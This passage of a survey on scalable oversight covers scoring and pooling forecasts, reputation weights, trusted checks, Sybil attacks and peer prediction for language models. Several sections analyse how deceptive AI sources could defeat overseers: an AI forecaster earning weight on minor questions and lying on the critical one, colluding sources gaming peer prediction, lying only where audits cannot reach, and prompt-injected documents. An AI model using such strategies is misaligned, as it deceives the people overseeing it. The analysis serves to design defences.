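The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *x* equals *q*. The second term depends on how uncertain the question is, so a forecaster can get a good score by answering easy questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance on one set of forecasting questions to question difficulty. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

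The logarithmic score, also proper, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the event happens, their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic score therefore suits an overseer who worries about rare disasters.

Under both rules, honesty is the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about the score and acts alone. Suppose two forecasters believe 60% and 80%, and agree that both will report 70%. Their combined Brier penalty falls either way, from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event happens and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't, and the overseer never learns that they disagreed. Neyman constructs a joint payment scheme that prevents this, but leaves open whether any scheme can prevent broader kinds of coordination.

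### Pooling forecasts

An overseer with several forecasts usually needs one number. The linear pool is a weighted average, $\sum_i w_i p_i$, with weights that add to 1. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when an expert is nearly certain. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert checked the first bed and another checked the second, and neither saw it. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest evenly. The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, although the experts together have almost ruled out the other two. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. The logarithmic pool also tends to do better on real data.

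The same sensitivity to extreme forecasts is dangerous when a forecaster is hostile. Suppose nine forecasters put an event at 90%, a hostile tenth reports one in a billion, and all have equal weight. The linear pool is 81%, while the logarithmic pool is 48%. An overseer can limit the damage by capping extreme forecasts, but a cap also discards some of what an honest expert learned by checking directly.

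### Extremizing

On a yes-or-no question, both pools give an answer within the range of the individual forecasts, which is sometimes too cautious. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from zero to one, with every value equally likely. Two forecasters predict tomorrow's flip. Each starts at 1/2, sees one flip land heads today, and moves to 2/3. The pooled forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it should be 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice.

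*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a different coin puzzle. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair and one two-headed coin, and the forecasters estimate the chance that it is two-headed. As before, a forecaster who sees one flip land heads estimates 2/3, but two separate heads now justify 4/5. The flips are independent once the type of coin is known, so each head doubles the odds, from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1. Two forecasts of 2/3 can therefore call for a combined forecast of 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, and the overseer cannot tell which from the forecasts alone.

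Extremizing pushes the pooled forecast away from the prior, which is the probability before anyone saw evidence. One method adds up the forecasters' movements from the prior *p*₀ and allows the weights to total more than 1:

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\sum_i w_i\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

If ten forecasters all say 70% and the prior is 50%, weights that total 1 leave the combined forecast at 70%. Weights that total 2, which Neyman reports as a good choice on real data, raise it to 84%. If the ten had wholly independent evidence, each should get a weight of 1, and the combined forecast would be 99.98%. But if nine of them had copied the tenth, 70% would be right, and any extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on where the forecasts came from, which no accuracy score measures.

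Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask how well an aggregator can do without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. They let an adversary choose the overlap and measure error by squared distance. The benchmark is someone who knows everything the experts know, and a method's score is the share it captures of that person's improvement on the prior. Without some restriction no method can guarantee anything. If two experts each see one of two coin tosses and the question is whether the tosses match, each can only say 50%, though together they know the answer. The paper therefore assumes, roughly, that each extra expert's information is worth less the more the aggregator already knows. These are the guaranteed shares:

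| Experts | Trust one at random | Average | Most any method can guarantee without the prior | Average, then extremize from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% | 31.4% |

An overseer who knows the prior can therefore guarantee more by averaging and extremizing the experts' estimates than any method can without knowing the prior. But the adversary in this model chooses only what information each expert has. Every expert reports an honest estimate, and the method treats them all alike, so the result supports pooling estimates more than weighting experts by their record.

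### Learning the weights from outcomes

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is the standard way to turn a record into weights without assuming anything about the forecasters. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. Give each of the *N* forecasters a weight of 1.
2. On each question, pick a forecaster at random with probability proportional to weight, and use that forecast.
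3. When the outcome arrives, give every forecaster a loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier penalty.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where η sets how fast the weights react, and go on to the next question.

With the Brier penalty, the overseer can use the weighted average of the forecasts instead of picking one at random by weight. The penalty for the weighted average is never higher than the expected penalty for the random pick.

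The guarantee comes from following the total weight. It starts at *N*, and it can never fall below the weight of the best forecaster. Whenever the forecasters with most of the weight do badly, the total shrinks quickly, so this cannot happen too often. For *T* questions, the argument gives

$$\text{loss of the pool}-\text{loss of the best forecaster}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The first term is the extra loss from starting without knowing which forecasters are good, and the second is the extra loss from reacting to luck. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the two terms equal and gives a total of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, the bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire. With ten forecasters and 1,000 questions, the extra loss is at most about 34, or 0.034 per question. Here $\eta$ is about 0.136,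 so a forecaster who is certain and wrong on a question keeps 87% of their weight.

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes and forecasts, including one designed by an adversary. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, prove that it cannot be lowered for this algorithm. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that in the worst case the extra loss must grow with the square root of *T* ln *N*, so other algorithms can improve only the constant. The bound limits loss only relative to the best forecaster, so the pool can still do badly if all the forecasters are bad.

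The choice of η matters more when a forecaster is malicious. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) models an expert who knows the true outcomes, sees the full history, and times its errors to do the most damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) studies such an expert alongside one honest expert. The classical algorithm cannot resist the malicious expert, while a version that adapts η is optimal in the long run. This may be because the term η*T*/8 in the formula above grows in proportion to the number of questions when η stays fixed.

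### Earning weight and spending it

The guarantee limits total loss, but an overseer may care about one question far more than the rest. Suppose nine honest forecasters have an average Brier penalty of 0.2, and the tenth is an AI system that has more information and averages 0.1. With the settings above, the system holds half the weight after about 160 questions and more than 99.99% after 999. On the thousandth question, the system forecasts a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous, when the model is in fact dangerous.

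The pool's forecast is also 1%, and it takes a penalty of 0.98. The system's total loss is then about 101, so the guarantee limits the pool's total to about 135, well below the 200 that each honest forecaster would have incurred. The overseer has done well by the algorithm's measure, even though the system followed the reputation strategy from Sobel's model, gaining weight on 999 small questions and using it on the one that mattered.

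The overseer could scale each loss by the question's stakes. If the last question matters a thousand times as much as any other, a complete miss on it counts as a loss of 1 and a miss elsewhere as a loss of 0.001. The AI system's 999 good answers then raise its share of the weight only from 10% to 10.1%, and the honest forecasters decide the last question. But the overseer has learned almost nothing from those answers, and would have learned just as little from an honest system. The guarantee also becomes useless, since it allows an extra loss of 34 when the most anyone can lose over all 1,000 questions is about 2. Good answers on small questions can justify trusting a source on a large one only if the source behaves the same way on both, and a proper score cannot establish that.

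### Evidence from tournaments and markets

The case for weighting people by their record comes mostly from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of several research teams in a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, held from 2011 to 2015. The project used the Brier score to grade volunteers' probability forecasts of geopolitical events. Each year it named roughly the top 2% "superforecasters" and teamed them with each other. They kept outperforming the others in later years, so luck alone did not explain their records.

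The project gave more weight to people with better records when it pooled their forecasts, and it also extremized the pooled forecasts, moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Satopää and colleagues cite evidence that extremizing can improve pooled forecasts of international events. The project also trained forecasters and let them work in teams, so we cannot tell from its success how much the weights alone contributed.

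AI forecasters now provide much larger samples. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with AI bots. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within what chance could produce, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had trailed by 20.03. Choosing bots by their results matters, but a top ten picked from final rankings includes some lucky bots, so an overseer choosing beforehand would gain less.

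A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had caught up on that benchmark, which draws its questions from prediction markets and statistical series. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

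Combining good human and AI forecasts has brought surprisingly little. *ForecastGym* (2026) blended the average forecast of four models with a market price, and the Brier score improved steadily as the weight moved towards the market:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

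Weighting by record would have worked here because it would have given the market nearly all the weight. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), on predicting how well new ventures would do, also found no gain from combining the best human with the best model. Adding weaker judges generally made the forecasts worse. A market's forecast is hard to improve by combining it with others, partly because the market already does some weighting by record, since traders who have been right have more money to bet.

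The results are better on questions where the crowd's forecast is less informative. Murphy gave a forecasting agent the market price as a starting point where one existed, and compared it with a baseline that used the price for market questions and historical frequencies for the rest. Scores were calculated as 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score and a higher result is better. The agent scored 3.4 points above the baseline overall. It led by 4.5 points on questions about statistical series and by 2.3 points on market questions, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

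Ranking sources by accuracy also rewards copying, because a model that repeats a market price gets the market's excellent score but gives the overseer no new information. Vaticinus Research (2026) examined 370,972 resolved forecasts from leading models and used the logarithmic score to measure what each added to the price. The average gain was about 0.001, equivalent to multiplying the probability assigned to the actual outcome by 1.001. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though in only one round of questions. Some prediction markets pay each forecaster their own score minus the previous forecaster's, so copying earns nothing.

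A less accurate source can be preferable if its errors are more independent. Suppose two forecasters of a quantity each have a mean squared error of 0.04, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their forecasts lowers the mean squared error only to 0.038. Replacing one of them with a forecaster whose mean squared error is 0.06, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other's, lowers it to 0.025. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this pattern among leading language models, many of which make highly correlated predictions. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to the best combinations because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Weights based only on each source's score don't account for this, so an overseer also needs a record of which sources make the same mistakes.

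### Claims that never resolve

Many claims an overseer must judge never resolve, or resolve too late to help. The overseer can still apply the pooling formulas to these claims, but cannot use outcomes to set the weights or the amount of extremizing. Multiplicative weights stops updating because there is no loss without an outcome, so each source keeps the weight it had after its last scored question. Methods that score sources without outcomes require their own assumptions.

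The overseer can still judge a source's unresolved claims by its record on resolved ones, if the source is equally reliable on both. There is little evidence about when this holds. Alexander considers it unknown how far AI forecasters' success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people who in 2022 had forecast long-term risks to humanity. On the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters did about as well as specialists. A strong general record therefore gave no clear advantage over expertise on these questions, and the long-term questions have not yet resolved.

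Many public statements can eventually be checked, but people rarely go back to check them. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes using language models to check them routinely. The system would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A model would compare the factual claims with primary sources and the predictions with later events, and check whether the person kept the promises on time. Readers would see a separate rating for each type, with the assessments behind it, and perhaps a warning that someone reliable on one topic overpromises on another.

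Forethought estimates that assessing one person would take hundreds to tens of thousands of claims and cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. For vague claims, it suggests averaging the score over plausible readings. For disputed claims, it would let users name the sources they trust or mark the claim as controversial, so the rating depends on someone's earlier judgment of reliability. It also expects unreliable figures to attack the ratings, set up rival tools, or sue.

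A small working example is AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which links news reports to logged predictions by prominent people. In August 2026 it matched a claim by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to an article on how AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. Each item quotes an archived source, so the evidence survives if someone deletes the original.

Scoring people who choose their own claims is harder. Tournament forecasters all answer the same questions, but a politician can build a high rating from statements that were never in doubt. Forethought proposes tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. This would expose someone who makes only safe claims, but not someone who makes interesting and accurate claims for years so that people will believe a single false one later.

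## Hostile majorities, trusted checks and peer prediction

Truth-discovery algorithms cannot determine from yes-or-no claims alone whether the majority or the minority is honest, and forecasters' records help only with questions whose answers eventually become known. An overseer whose sources are mostly hostile therefore needs information of its own. One kind is a trusted check, a question whose answer the overseer can establish without relying on those sources. A modest number of checks can be enough even when most sources collude.

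### Finding an honest minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove a result of this kind about ratings. A manager has *n* items of unknown quality, such as student essays, and wants to find the best fraction β. A fraction α of the *n* raters are reliable, meaning that on average they give an item the score the manager would give it, and their errors are independent. The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores up to *k* random items, then the manager scores *k*₀ items.

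With 99% probability, the manager can then choose a set whose average quality, on a scale from zero to one, is at most ε below that of the true best set. Up to constant factors, this requires

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4},\qquad k_0\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

Neither number depends on *n*, so the manager's workload is the same for a million raters as for a thousand. That workload depends only logarithmically on the share of honest raters.

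This small number of checks is enough because the reliable raters agree with one another. If they make up a fifth of the raters, they form a bloc of that size with nearly the same ranking of the items. Colluders can form blocs too, but at most five separate blocs of that size can exist, so the manager has to judge only those blocs instead of thousands of individual raters. The manager scores some random items itself, compares each bloc's favourites with those scores, and keeps the bloc that matches best.

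Finding the blocs is the harder step, because two raters have rarely scored any of the same items. The algorithm looks for a completed table of raters and items in which the rows follow only a few patterns. It also limits every rater to the same number of favourites. Without that limit, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who liked only a tenth.

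If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager needs its own scores, because the adversaries could behave exactly like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled.

The theorem is better evidence about how many checks the manager needs than about the total effort required. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the manager must give about 6,200 scores, but each rater must give 12.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that the raters' figure is the best possible. The guarantee also concerns only the average quality of the selected items. If the manager selects 1,000 items, an ε of 0.1 allows 100 worthless items in place of perfect ones, so colluders who rate honestly except when promoting a few favourites could stay within the bound.

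### What trusted checks cost

An overseer can also use checks to test a single source directly. Suppose it wants to know whether a source is right 80% or 60% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of error. It checks *n* random answers and decides on 80% if more than 70% of them are right. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed rate misses the true rate by *t* or more in a given direction:

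$$P(\text{miss by }t\text{ or more})\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With *t* = 0.1, the limit falls to 5% at about 150 checks. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that about 60 are enough. Smaller differences take many more checks to detect. By the same bound, telling 80% from 70% takes about 600.

If all the sources answer the same questions, the overseer can use each check to judge every source. It then needs about 380 checks in total to keep the chance of misjudging any of 100 sources below 5%. If every source answers different questions, it needs about 380 for each, or 38,000 in total. Grouping the sources into blocs first is one way to avoid needing so many checks.

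Rare lies are harder to detect than poor accuracy:

| Share of answers that are lies | Chance that 50 random checks find none | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 2,995 |

A source that saves its single lie for the most important of 1,000 questions will therefore usually survive fifty audits.

The threat of an audit might deter such a source if the penalty is large enough. When the overseer checks 5% of answers, the source gains on average by lying unless the loss from being caught is at least 19 times the gain from getting away with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh penalties let an overseer check very little, but that most real payment schemes cannot charge people for bad work. A source that cares mainly about one lie also has little to fear from losing its reputation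 afterwards.

All these figures depend on the source being unable to predict which answers will be checked. Suppose an overseer can check the answers to only 100 of 1,000 questions because the rest are too hard. A source that recognises those 100 can answer them honestly and lie on the other 900, and the overseer will find no lies even if it checks all 100. Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager score items after everyone else, so the raters cannot adapt to its choices. This timing is not enough in scalable oversight, because a question's difficulty may reveal whether the overseer could ever check it. The overseer would have to pick some hard questions at random after the source has answered, and investigate them for as long as necessary.

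### One actor with many names

The share of honest sources means little if one actor can create sources at will. Douceur shows in *The Sybil Attack* that in large networks without a central authority to certify identities, one actor can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination. If 20 honest raters face 20 hostile ones and the hostile side opens 160 more accounts, the honest share falls from a half to a tenth, and the work required of each rater under Steinhardt and colleagues' bound grows 125-fold.

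*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Honest users can do nearly as well as if they had dealt only with each other from the start, even when most users are hostile and coordinate. But no method can identify dishonest users without some loss to honest ones. Over the first *k* dealings per user, each dishonest identity causes the honest users a combined loss that grows at least as fast as the square root of *k*. Christiano assumes verifiable identities because an attacker who could create new ones freely could cause that loss repeatedly.

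*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews the defences. Some make identities hard to obtain, for example by requiring people to appear in person. Others distrust newcomers, which is unfair to honest ones but removes the benefit of abandoning a bad record. Huang and colleagues' formula partly does this, since a source with no record multiplies the odds by one and so has no influence. Prost also cites a proof that no reputation rule can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike, while some rules that start from particular trusted identities can.

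*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this last idea to markets where AI agents buy services. It rates a provider by the payment links between that provider and a buyer's existing trusted network. One of its methods treats trust as a flow through these links, so an attacker who adds accounts behind a single link cannot increase the flow through that link. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, using records of 66 million transactions, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers spent and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard system based on similarities between buyers.

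### Scoring sources against one another

When an overseer can check nothing, it can still use peer prediction, which scores a source by how well its answer helps predict another source's answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005. Suppose two sources independently investigate a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and each reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. When one finds that the claim is true, the other will find the same with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A common version of the score is

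$$\ln\frac{P(\text{peer's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})}{P(\text{peer's answer})}$$

A source earns ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if its answer matches its peer's, and loses 0.45 if the two answers differ. If the peer is honest, a source expects to gain about 0.07 by reporting its real finding and to lose 0.21 by reporting the opposite. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither source can gain by changing its strategy alone, even though nobody learns whether the claim was true.

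Two sources that stop reporting honestly together can earn as much as before, or more. If both report the opposite of what they find, they agree just as often, and each still has an expected reward of 0.07. If both say "true" whatever they find, they always match and each earns 0.31, more than four times the reward for honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes the general point that honesty is only one of many equilibria, and that the uninformative ones can offer rewards at least as high.

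Later methods compare answers across several questions. One rule awards a point when two sources agree on the same question and subtracts a point when their answers to two different questions agree. Sources that always say "true" score 1 − 1 = 0, while the honest pair above averages 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But two sources could arrange to say "true" only when a question contains an even number of letters. They would always match on the same question and match about half the time across questions, averaging about 0.50.

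Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. In their main example, students grade each other's essays. Judging an essay properly takes effort, but its length is obvious, and graders who all score by length will agree with one another. If sources can coordinate on such a signal, no scheme that uses only their reports, with no advance information about how the answers are distributed, can guarantee that honest reporting earns the highest reward.

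Gao and colleagues then consider student graders whose work a teaching assistant sometimes checks. In the simple scheme, a student earns a reward for matching the assistant on a checked essay and a fixed amount for an unchecked one. Honest work is then the best strategy whatever the other students do. Adding peer prediction requires more checks than the simple scheme before honesty becomes the equilibrium with the highest reward, and this holds for every applicable method they knew of.

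Xu and colleagues dispute the conclusion in that paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". They point to earlier experiments in which peer prediction was about as sensitive to changes in effort as random checks on 20% of the tasks, when workers were already trying reasonably hard. In their own model, they assume that workers truthfully report what they see. The model is therefore good evidence that peer prediction can discourage laziness, but Gao and colleagues' result is more relevant to sources that want to mislead.

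### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question in free text and show their reasoning. A separate model, the expert, calculates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives the increase in log-probability as its score. Participants take turns in both roles, so a participant does well if its answers help the expert predict the other participants' answers. The expert can be far weaker than the participants because it only has to assign probabilities to text.

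If everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and its reward is at least as high as that of any other equilibrium. Always saying "true" earns no reward here, because the answer gives no information to an expert that knows the participants' strategy. The proof assumes that each participant has only its own private answer to work from, so it does not cover participants that share a signal like essay length or have agreed on a false answer. A second theorem does not require shared initial beliefs if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

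To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert had 135 million parameters, and the reward used no answer key. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training with rewards from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The scored answers came from four copies of the Llama model, only one of which was told to deceive, so the experiment had an honest majority.

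A second set of experiments tested how well each scoring method could tell honest copies of a model from deceptive ones by their answers to questions. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and worked well with participants more than 100 times the expert's size. The same trend appeared with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

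Qiu and colleagues explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness makes little difference, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness. Honest testimony therefore improves the weak juror's predictions a great deal, and false testimony does much more damage.

This advantage disappears when the expert is about as large as the participants. In a test with participants of 0.5B to 8B parameters, the scores from a 0.5B expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correct answers. With a 7B expert, the correlation was −0.16, while a 7B judge reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to almost none in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers,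 so in practice the method still needs some trusted checks.

The experiments also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7B expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better than the honest ones. With a 0.36B expert, the honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceivers were copies of one model that were told to deceive and answered separately. Models that had agreed on a false answer and the reasoning for it would predict one another's text much better, and should be harder to expose.

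The theorem probably explains little of the small expert's success against two deceivers. If an expert's probabilities are consistent, the score is symmetric, meaning that *A* helps predict *B* exactly as much as *B* helps predict *A*. Two deceivers who predict each other as well as two honest models do should therefore earn the same score. Something else must separate the deceivers from the honest models, such as how plausible the small model itself rates each answer, and a strong adversary might learn to exploit that.

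### Truthful Text Summarization

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply peer prediction to documents instead of models. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization, scores the documents that a search returns and removes the unreliable ones before a language model summarises the rest. To score a document, it

1. drafts a summary from the other documents and splits it into individual claims;
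2. asks a language model whether each document supports, contradicts or says nothing about each claim;
3. gives the document credit when it agrees with another document on a claim, minus the rate at which the two agree on unrelated claims;
4. keeps the document if its average score passes a threshold.

Because the claims come from other documents, an author cannot choose the questions for its own test. To save computation, the system splits the documents into two groups and tests each group on claims from the other.

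Let η be the probability that a document supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. A document that is right 90% of the time has an η of 0.8, one that ignores the truth has an η of zero, and one that always takes the false side has an η of −1. If half the claims are true and every document takes a position on all of them, the expected score is

$$\tfrac12\;\eta_{\text{document}}\times(\text{average }\eta\text{ of the other documents})$$

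If the other documents are informative on average, a source maximises its expected score by reporting what it found. With enough claims, a suitable threshold then admits honest sources and rejects uninformative ones almost every time. The proof also requires sources' errors to be independent given the truth.

When the other documents are misleading on average, the formula rewards lying. Suppose two honest sources are right 90% of the time and five colluders take the false side of every claim. An honest source's peers have an average η of −0.7, so its expected score is −0.28. A colluder's peers have an average η of −0.4, so its expected score is 0.20, far above the threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used.

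Their main experiments had an honest majority. For each question, they gave the system four faithful rewrites of a reference answer, a short but correct answer, a deceptive document, and a document with a false answer and a prompt injection, which is text that instructs the summarising model to ignore the other sources. These are the shares of summaries that gave the right answer:

| Questions | Ordinary summary | Only claims with majority support | Truthful Text Summarization |
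|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.1% | 38.6% | 72.3% |
| ClashEval, six topics including news and drugs | 15.6% | 38.4% | 77.1% |

The gains are large, but the test favoured the system because its four best sources were rewrites of the same passage, so they agreed on details that independent authors would often have reported differently. On 43 questions with real web pages, to which the researchers added prompt injections and some deceptive pages, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. The page with the injection scored lowest by a clear margin, but the deceptive page scored 0.047, close to the lowest score for a truthful page, 0.049. The system was therefore much better at removing injected instructions than at removing plausible falsehoods.

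Jiang and colleagues also tested a bloc of four documents that contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on majority agreement gave the bloc the highest scores, and only 9.5% of the summaries produced with that rule were right. Truthful Text Summarization scored the bloc close to zero, and 74.2% of its summaries were right. This shows that Truthful Text Summarization can resist sources that coordinate without regard to the truth. The experiment did not include sources that agree on a particular lie, which are a different case because their answers vary with the truth.

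The researchers acknowledge that if ten sources agree and one contradicts them, their method gives no reason to prefer the one. They suggest weighting each peer by its prior reliability. In the example with five colluders, giving each colluder a tenth of an honest source's weight changes the expected scores to 0.08 for honest sources and −0.25 for colluders. The system would then keep the right documents, but the weights would have to come from outside those documents, for example from trusted checks on earlier questions.

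## Experiments on whether language models give more weight to reliable sources

An overseer can use truth discovery, scored forecasts or trusted checks to estimate how reliable its sources are. If the overseer is a language model, it must then give a claim more weight when the source is more reliable. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with results that range from almost no effect to a complete reversal of the model's answer.

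Early work studied the text of documents. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models webpages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models favoured pages that were closely relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people treat as signs of quality, such as scientific references. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed giving the model a short profile of each outlet's reliability and bias, and released 6,709 such profiles. The profiles helped both people and models. Later experiments varied the source while keeping the text the same, and found that an outlet's name can determine a model's choice. They also found that many models can read a source's record correctly but ignore it when they answer, so a good profile is not always enough.

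### Learn2Discern

Learn2Discern is a large experiment on claims attributed to real news sites. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, each with the same steps:

1. Ask a question with a numeric answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The model's answer is its prior.
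2. Multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim.
3. Tell the model that a named news site said the answer is that number, and ask what it thinks now.
4. Record the new answer, the posterior.

The researchers attributed these invented claims to real news sites, which let them vary the reliability of the source and the accuracy of the claim independently. They used 132 sites, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability with low, medium or high popularity. The reliability scores combine several sets of ratings that largely agree.

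Ashkinaze and colleagues propose three axioms for how a model should respond, each with its own measure:

- *Source discernment*: a model should move further for a more reliable source. The measure is the rank correlation between the site's reliability and the size of the update, |posterior − prior|.
- *Truth discernment*: a model should move further when the claim is closer to the truth than its prior was. The measure is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the improvement on offer, |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|.
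- *Correct defence*: a model whose prior is correct should keep it when a source contradicts it. The measure is how often it does.

Suppose the true answer is 40 and the model first says 50. Adopting a claim of 40 would reduce the model's error by 10, while adopting a claim of 80 would increase it by 30, so the model should move further in response to the claim of 40. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed with all three axioms.

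Source discernment was close to zero for every model. Across the experiment, the size of the update had a correlation of about 0.03 with the site's reliability and about 0.07 with its popularity. The source therefore had little effect, and its popularity mattered more than its reliability.

The correlation pools questions whose answers differ enormously in size, which could bury a modest effect. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared trials with the same question and the same claim. There the models moved further for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, with ties counting as half. These are the results for some of the models:

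| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |

GPT-5 scored best on truth discernment and correct defence, but its source discernment was hardly better than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer and larger models generally did better on the first two measures but not on source discernment. The researchers suggest that a model can judge a claim by general reasoning, whereas judging a news site requires knowledge of that site, which training may not supply.

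Models also made the best use of outside claims on the data sets where their own answers were already accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and data set, the correlation between initial accuracy and the quality of the updates was 0.58. This is a problem for scalable oversight because the overseer most needs outside claims on the questions it cannot answer.

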